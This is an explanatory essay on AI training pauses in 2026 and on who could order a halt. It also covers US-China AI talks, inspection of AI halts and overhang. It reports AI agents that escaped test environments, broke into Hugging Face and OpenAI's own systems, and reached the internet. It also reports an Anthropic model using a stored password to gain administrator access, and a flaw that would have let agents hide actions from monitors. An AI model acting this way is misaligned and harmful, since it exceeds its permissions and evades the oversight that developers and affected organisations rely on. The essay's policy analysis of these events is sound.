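OpenAI's pauses began after its models attacked another company. In July it was testing AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) on hacking problems. The agents left the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. After finding on 20 July that agents had also compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The company then reviewed each piece of affected work to decide what could safely restart.

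OpenAI had already made a smaller pause. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the same day, it disclosed that it had cut off internal access to a model trained for long tasks. The model had failed in ways the company's tests had not caught.

The second trigger for the summer pauses was OpenAI's forecast, announced on 7 August, that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", a level in its safety policy for models that can attack well-protected systems without human help. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily" informed the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The government had therefore not ordered the delay.

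Pausing was more inconvenient than ruinous. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts consulted for Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. The new safeguards will cost more over time, because monitoring a model takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model itself uses. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI's engineers will therefore make small halts of this kind routinely.

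Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). The same article quotes a sceptic who wondered whether laboratories would start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly. The Hugging Face attack makes it unlikely that OpenAI did this, but an outsider could not rule it out from the company's statements alone.

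OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, while still holding back some smaller experiments. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's evidence on Astra's behaviour. One test used the hardest hacking tasks from the evaluation that had gone wrong in July and let the model attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 per cent of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed and ran the test itself and decided that the result was good enough.

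### The September stop and the model OpenAI held back

About three weeks after the restart, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped much more than it had in August, including internal use of its frontier models.

OpenAI tested its repairs by having teams of agents try to break out. The Tribune reported that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

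The public learned of the restart on 23 October, about three weeks late. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the patches.

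OpenAI later said the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It gave no figure, but complained that it had decided to pause without knowing whether rival laboratories followed similar standards.

In late September reporters also learned that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. On 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra to professional users. The next day it confirmed that it had delayed GPT-6.1 to have more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Customers who wanted a better Astra waited a few weeks longer than planned. The shelved version may never appear, but OpenAI had a substitute, in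 the sense used for older technologies, ready almost at once.

A company that holds back a model's release can still use the model itself. Employees of both companies told Axios in November that some unreleased models were more capable than anything on sale and harder to control. Exame reports that they were discussing whether to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories or to stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had announced either decision for its whole next generation of models. If a laboratory uses an unreleased model to build the next one, a halt on releases does little to slow the research.

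### Anthropic's pledge and Anthropic's delay

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. Under the new policy, it does not have to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

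In mid-August, with OpenAI's training partly stopped, Anthropic said its most capable models did not need a pause as long as the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and had paused riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its models, too, had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In its stock-market filing that October, Anthropic said a testing partner had wrongly left four of its models connected to the internet, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. When one model could not solve a task, it found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to an outside system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

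Anthropic disclosed in the same filing that it had put off pretraining its next frontier model for more than a month. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, which is probably the same one. He wanted better protection against theft of the model weights and better alignment, meaning models that behave as their developers intend. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

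Anthropic postponed the start of training, though several newspapers called this a training pause. It had no half-trained model to return to, so its decision was less of a midstream halt than OpenAI's. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security work, more than 100 others were following, and staff fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in the company's internal systems, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the lost time. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

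Anthropic also held back full internal use of one frontier model and the general release of some new ones. It adopted a rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of at least 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to investor pressure to release models quickly.

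Nobody outside Anthropic can check much of this. A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the day pretraining begins. Its author still believes the delay was real, because a false statement in a stock-market filing carries legal risk. That is a good reason, but the filing can't show whether the six-week delay held up anything that would otherwise have gone ahead, such as training a model that was ready. Anthropic released updated versions of its top models on 9 November as usual.

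Anthropic's conduct over the year fits its written policy poorly. In February it gave up its promise to pause, and nine months later it delayed a major training run though no rule required it to. OpenAI has a general commitment to slow or stop if going ahead would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", and it describes the August pause as acting on this commitment. But OpenAI also decides which risks are unacceptable. Amodei similarly promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz, a commentator who supports much stricter rules, replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain how the company would find this out.

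### Who else could order a stop

The European Commission has the clearest legal power. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, tell the developer to restrict its availability in the European market or withdraw it, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. But the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission could therefore keep a finished model out of Europe much more easily than stop a training run in California.

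In the spring of 2023, Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks, until the company changed how it handled personal data. The order could not stop training in the United States, which did not depend on the Italian service.

The United States has no federal law designed to stop a training run for safety reasons. A president might try to use emergency powers, but nobody has tested whether courts would accept that. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every 15 minutes in the first half of 2026. The law does not let the state order a halt. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring during training as well. That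 would give officials better information about work in progress, but no power to stop it.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditing. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke its promise would be embarrassed but not ordered to stop.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a federal law to create the missing power to block frontier AI work, but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Under Amodei's plan, public agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their training or release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. He also wants states to remain free to set stricter rules. If Congress barred the states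 from acting, opponents of a risky project could ask only the federal government to halt it.

OpenAI published a rival proposal within hours. Under it, laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people and show they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Diario TI reports that the plan gives governments no specific role and does not specify who would check the limits or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored them. Amodei's plan would at least let an official order an unwilling company to stop.

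### Boards and shareholders

A company's directors can stop its research without any new law. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its stated public purpose (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). This duty gives them a defence if a halt costs shareholders money, but it doesn't require them to order one.

A few people control Anthropic. A single special share gives its seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust of five people with no financial stake chooses most of the directors, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Public shareholders therefore can't easily force the company to stop or prevent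 it from stopping. The founders have about as much formal authority to order a long halt as anybody in the industry.

Formal authority may not be enough to stop frontier AI work. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, then agreed within days to take him back after most of the staff threatened to leave. The dispute was not about a halt, but the board clearly had the formal power to dismiss him. OpenAI's staff could take their skills elsewhere, while the engineers of the supersonic airliner had no other company where they could build it.

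Investors have more influence through the share price. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines, according to Tech Trenches. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors approved. They evidently didn't panic over a six-week delay, but they might react differently to a six-month one.

### What ends ordinary AI projects

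Companies and public bodies abandon less ambitious AI systems all the time. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, looked for the reasons. They began with 48 articles, reports and other sources, added 32 that those had cited, and then searched for another 80 on particular topics. From these they drew up six groups of reasons:

- ethical concerns, such as discrimination or misuse
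- objections from employees, users or campaigners
- technical problems, such as missing data or poor performance
- changes in an organisation's priorities
- shortages of money, skills or computing power
- legal risk

They then compared the list with real cases from a database of AI incidents and with a survey of practitioners. Organisations often abandoned projects for reasons unrelated to ethics, although academics who study responsible AI tend to stress ethical risk.

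The study mostly covers ordinary systems, where a failed project is unlikely to bring down the organisation behind it. Frontier models have almost none of the problems that usually end a project. Customers want them, company leaders are committed to them, performance has kept improving, and their developers have far less reason to worry about running out of money. The security failures of 2026 more closely resemble the technical problems on the study's list, but they stopped work only until engineers had fixed them.

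### Money that Congress does not have to renew

No yearly vote like the one that ended the supersonic airliner decides whether a frontier AI company can continue.

Anthropic could keep training for a long time even if its investors lost interest. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, against $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Its reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the period is misleading because most of it came from a rise in the value of bonds that investors could convert into shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Mowshowitz calculates that more cash came in than went out and that the company had $131 billion in hand before it sold shares to the public. The sale raised another $81.3 billion.

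OpenAI looks more dependent on new money. Its revenue reportedly grew from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Those figures came from investors, and OpenAI has not confirmed them. If they are right, investors could refuse to fund OpenAI for another year, roughly as Congress did with Boeing. But the same investors were disappointed that OpenAI was growing more slowly than Anthropic, so they are unlikely to restrain it. A market crash might end the funding anyway. Worries about debt and slow returns had already set off a worldwide fall in technology shares by October. A crash would resemble the earlier AI winters more than a decision to stop for safety.

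Spending commitments make a halt harder. By November Anthropic had contractual obligations of $895.4 billion, most of them apparently for computing power. That is almost 14 years of revenue at the $65 billion annual rate it had reportedly reached in July. The company's revenue is growing fast, and it could use many of the chips to serve existing customers, so a halt on training would not waste all the money. But Anthropic has agreed to pay for capacity that makes sense only if demand keeps rising, and it expects better models to bring that demand.

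A two-week pause costs an AI company almost nothing, because the model weights stay in storage and the products keep selling. But a permanent halt on new models would leave the company owing hundreds of billions of dollars, with no promise of help from anyone. Boeing was in nearly the opposite position in May 1971, since it stood to get its money back if the airliner stayed cancelled.

None of the pauses of 2026 lasted long enough to test this. OpenAI and Anthropic kept selling the models they had released while they repaired their research systems or prepared for the next run. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that training delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors. According to Mowshowitz, it also told them that it would slow down further only as part of an industry-wide effort.

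## Rivals, checking and restarting in frontier AI

OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 did not bind other developers. Google, Meta and xAI also develop frontier models in the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek are among the Chinese companies trying to match the American ones. Some developers, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated that these open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

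If every developer of closed models stopped for a year and open-weight developers kept up their pace, the open models would catch up after about four months and lead for the other eight. Open-weight developers might slow down without a leader to copy, since copying a proven method is easier than finding a new one. But a halt that excluded them could still fail within the year if it aimed to hold back the most capable AI everywhere.

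### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of AI companies backed a joint slowdown in a letter. In September, Dario Amodei argued for one in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

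Accepting evaluators is the easiest part of Amodei's plan, because they can report on a laboratory's work without slowing it down. A shared pace would be a bigger sacrifice for the companies, and at the end of November OpenAI and Anthropic were still publishing rival plans for one. Agreeing with competitors to hold back products may also raise concerns under competition law.

Stephen Enke explored slowing the two airliner programmes together but found France committed to Concorde. Amodei and Altman, by contrast, both say publicly that they want the industry to control its pace.

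So far they have had little help from the US government. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Trump as opposing "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his administration's name for AI. He sounded milder after meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, he told a reporter that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, wants Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

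### What the United States and China have agreed

China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, when Xi visited Washington, they agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Both governments described the dialogue's purpose as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", in statements quoted by *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but neither promised to slow anything down.

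The incident channel still needs a lot of work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. He thought a likely example of such an incident was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

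On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader agenda. He expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The comparison would show officials in each country how the other judges whether a model is dangerous, which they would need to know to write a joint rule.

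Nine days later in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA noted that this understanding did not appear in any written statement from the meeting. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major. The governments set the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

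While they talked, the United States was trying to slow Chinese AI by other means. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) says the latest restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese models. Chinese leaders can hardly see the restrictions as shared restraint, since American developers keep their chips.

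Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries will allow. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

### No shielding problem and no missile

Heavy shielding and the success of ballistic missiles led both superpowers to drop the nuclear-powered aircraft. Frontier AI developers have not yet run into a shared obstacle like the shielding. Chinese companies are short of the best chips, but that is mostly because of American policy, and they are working around the shortage.

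The closest thing to a shared obstacle is the difficulty of controlling the models. A model that ignores its limits endangers the company that owns it as well as other people, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for roughly that reason. If nobody could make the next generation of models obey, companies on both sides of the Pacific might lose interest in building it, much as the air forces lost interest in a bomber that could not protect its crew. But OpenAI had a replacement for Astra on sale within weeks.

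Frontier AI also has no obvious substitute. Specialised AI systems could provide some of the benefits, in drug research for example, and existing models will remain useful, but neither would satisfy a government that wants to be ahead of its rival in general capability. Trump said in November that "whoever wins SI wins", and someone who believes that will not accept second place.

The nuclear test halts are a closer comparison because both sides still wanted what they had stopped. By Dulles's reasoning about those tests, American leaders should like a verified freeze on AI more than Chinese leaders would, because it would preserve the American lead. But Bessent says that Chinese models are used in cyberattacks and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*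 (2026). Anyone who thinks the United States must keep working to hold its lead will see a freeze as a loss.

Supporters of the American airliner used Concorde in much the same way, and the US Air Force did the same with a Soviet bomber that did not exist. Claims about Chinese AI are easier to check, at least for open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. Laboratories' unpublished work is harder to judge in either country.

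### What inspectors could see

A government that agreed to stop would want to know whether the other side had stopped too. Vermeer found that physical things are much easier to govern than information, and that a system like the one for nuclear technology might suit AI if AI needs large resources and equipment that inspectors can monitor. The largest training runs do need such resources and equipment.

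The chips for a frontier training run need big buildings, heavy cooling equipment and as much electricity as a city. Satellites can photograph the site, and the power company knows how much electricity it uses. A country would struggle to hide several new data centres of this size, though it might say they were for something else.

Electricity use can show that a data centre's chips are busy, but not whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions, since both draw a lot of power. To tell the difference, inspectors would need to enter the data centre, or have equipment there that they trusted, and look at how the chips work together. Pre-training makes thousands of chips exchange data constantly, while answering a question takes only a few. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary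 use. OpenAI's summer pauses were in reinforcement learning, and an outsider monitoring electricity use might not have noticed them.

Counting chips would help, because only a few companies can make the best ones. But the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 and, even with the seller's records, still doesn't know where all the chips are. In December Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, told Congress he believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips, Anews reports. A company can also rent chips in a third country without owning any.

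The export controls may make a later count harder still. Bessent said China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it can buy with a licence because it is trying to build its own supply. Alibaba says it is training its next flagship model on in-house chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The more Chinese chips these companies use, the less an American inspector can learn from Nvidia's sales.

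Other parts of the work leave almost nothing to photograph. Researchers can devise a better training method and test it on a few hundred chips in an ordinary server room, and a copy of a model's weights fits on a few portable drives. An agreement could forbid all of this, but to detect violations, inspectors would have to rely mainly on informants, staff interviews and chance discoveries. Barnett and colleagues found that even for the large sites, most plans for an AI halt depend on tools that nobody has built yet.

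### A limit that loses its force

Nuclear test monitoring has a similar gap, because its network cannot reliably detect explosions below about 500 tonnes of TNT. Explosions that small stay about equally useful to weapons designers from year to year, but small AI training runs become more useful every year because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power.

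If the computing needed for a given capability fell to a third of its previous level each year, a two-year halt on large training runs would end with it at a ninth of its starting level. If it fell to a sixth each year, it would end at 1/36. The table applies both rates to a model that would take 100,000 chips to train today, assuming the same chips and the same length of run.

| Length of halt | Chips needed if computing falls 3 times a year | Chips needed if it falls 6 times a year |
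| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| One year | 33,000 | 17,000 |
| Two years | 11,000 | 2,800 |
| Three years | 3,700 | 460 |

A site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, but one with 2,800 could fit inside an ordinary commercial data centre. To keep everyone below a fixed level of capability, negotiators would have to lower the computing limit every year, and inspectors would soon have to check thousands of sites instead of dozens.

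These rates are probably too high for a real halt, because researchers measured them while work was at full speed. Some methods can only be proven in large runs, which a halt would stop, and some researchers would leave the field. But a halt on large runs alone would free many people to work on efficiency. Nobody has measured the net effect. If progress slowed to 1.5 times a year, two years would cut the computing needed by a factor of only 2.25, and inspectors' job would be much easier.

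### How quickly work could restart

Unlike Boeing, an AI developer can keep what it needs to restart, including the half-trained model, the code and the records of the run. It can also use its chips to serve customers during the halt and return them to training afterwards, so it doesn't have to buy them again to restart.

A halt of several years would raise the cost of restarting somewhat, because engineers would forget details or find other jobs and the old chips would wear out. Los Alamos lost much of its knowledge of nuclear rockets because the whole programme closed. But if a halt applied only to new models and the old ones stayed in service, a company with hundreds of millions of users would keep replacing its chips and would still need engineers who understood its models, so most of the people and equipment would stay together.

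Being able to restart easily makes a halt easier to begin, because a company gives up less by trying one, but it also makes the halt easier to break. The United States aims to be able to test a nuclear weapon within two to three years of deciding to, while an AI developer that had kept everything ready might resume in days.

Governments could try to slow a restart by moving chips to sites that both sides watch, removing the fast connections that large runs need, or dismantling some data centres. Deleting the model weights would be less convincing, because nobody can prove that no other copy exists. Soviet scientists did not believe that the United States had destroyed its biological weapons, and the deletion of a file would be even harder to believe.

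### Would a halt end in a jump?

Critics of a pause worry about overhang. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* explains the argument with a scenario in which governments ban all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lift the ban completely. Chip makers would have kept improving their products, so developers could immediately train models with far more computing power than before. Capabilities might then climb very fast until they returned to their old trend. Safety researchers and everyone else would have less time with each new generation of models than if progress had been steady.

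AI Impacts searched for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress, mostly from a database of 135 technologies and a collection of 21 case studies. It wanted cases where a technology grew steadily, paused for an outside reason, and then caught up rapidly thanks to better inputs.

The closest match was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939, when war diverted industry, and made no significant progress until a jet-powered car broke it in 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, and private buyers could get them more easily after the first Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. The record rose very quickly for two years after the 1963 run, but it never quite reached the old trend and then stalled again. Record-breaking cars had little funding, and if they had mattered more, someone would probably have fitted a jet engine sooner.

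The graph for optical cables looks even more like an overhang, but nobody had stopped the work. Most new generations of cable needed one big change, but the one that produced this pattern needed three at once. AI Impacts also considered America's ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. It found no comparable prices from before and after the ban, but Americans drank less afterwards, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper to make.

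AI Impacts gives three possible reasons why overhang is uncommon. Temporary bans tend to last longer than planned or to leave permanent rules. A ban also discourages investors and students, who may not return quickly. If AI developers stop buying chips, chip makers have less reason to improve them. AI Impacts concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if the ban ended at all.

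The first reason fits the virus research pause, which overran by more than two years and was replaced by a review system. It doesn't fit OpenAI's pauses, which ended after weeks, with the company hurrying to catch up. The other two reasons have weakened since AI Impacts gave them, around the end of 2023. AI companies now have large revenues from customers and depend less on hype. They will keep buying chips as long as those customers use the existing models, so a halt on training alone would leave much of the demand for chips in place.

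AI Impacts also does not count how many of the graphs it searched contain a pause imposed from outside. If only a handful do, finding one doubtful case of overhang among them would not show that overhang is rare. The burst of Soviet nuclear tests after the first moratorium is arguably another partial case, though it does not prove that Soviet weapons had returned to an earlier trend.

During a halt in AI development, better methods could accumulate as well as chips. If researchers cut the computing needed for the same result by a factor of 9 over two years, and a dollar's worth of chips also became twice as powerful (an invented figure), the same budget would buy the equivalent of 18 times as much computing when the halt ended. Developers might not turn all of that into capability at once, because they would first have to find out which new methods worked in large runs.

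AI Impacts draws a comparison with nuclear power. Reactors were getting cheaper to build in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules helped reverse the trend. People who want looser rules hope costs might fall to a tenth of today's. They do not expect costs to fall a millionfold, as would happen if the industry could jump to where the old trend was heading.

Even a likely overhang wouldn't settle whether to halt. Two years of work on controlling AI might make a fast restart safer than steady progress without that work, though the research might fail. Governments could also halt chip production, but that would greatly harm everyone who uses chips for something else. Or they could raise the limit on training runs in stages, with time to test the models at each stage. That would spread out the jump in capabilities, but only if inspectors could tell whether a developer had skipped a stage.
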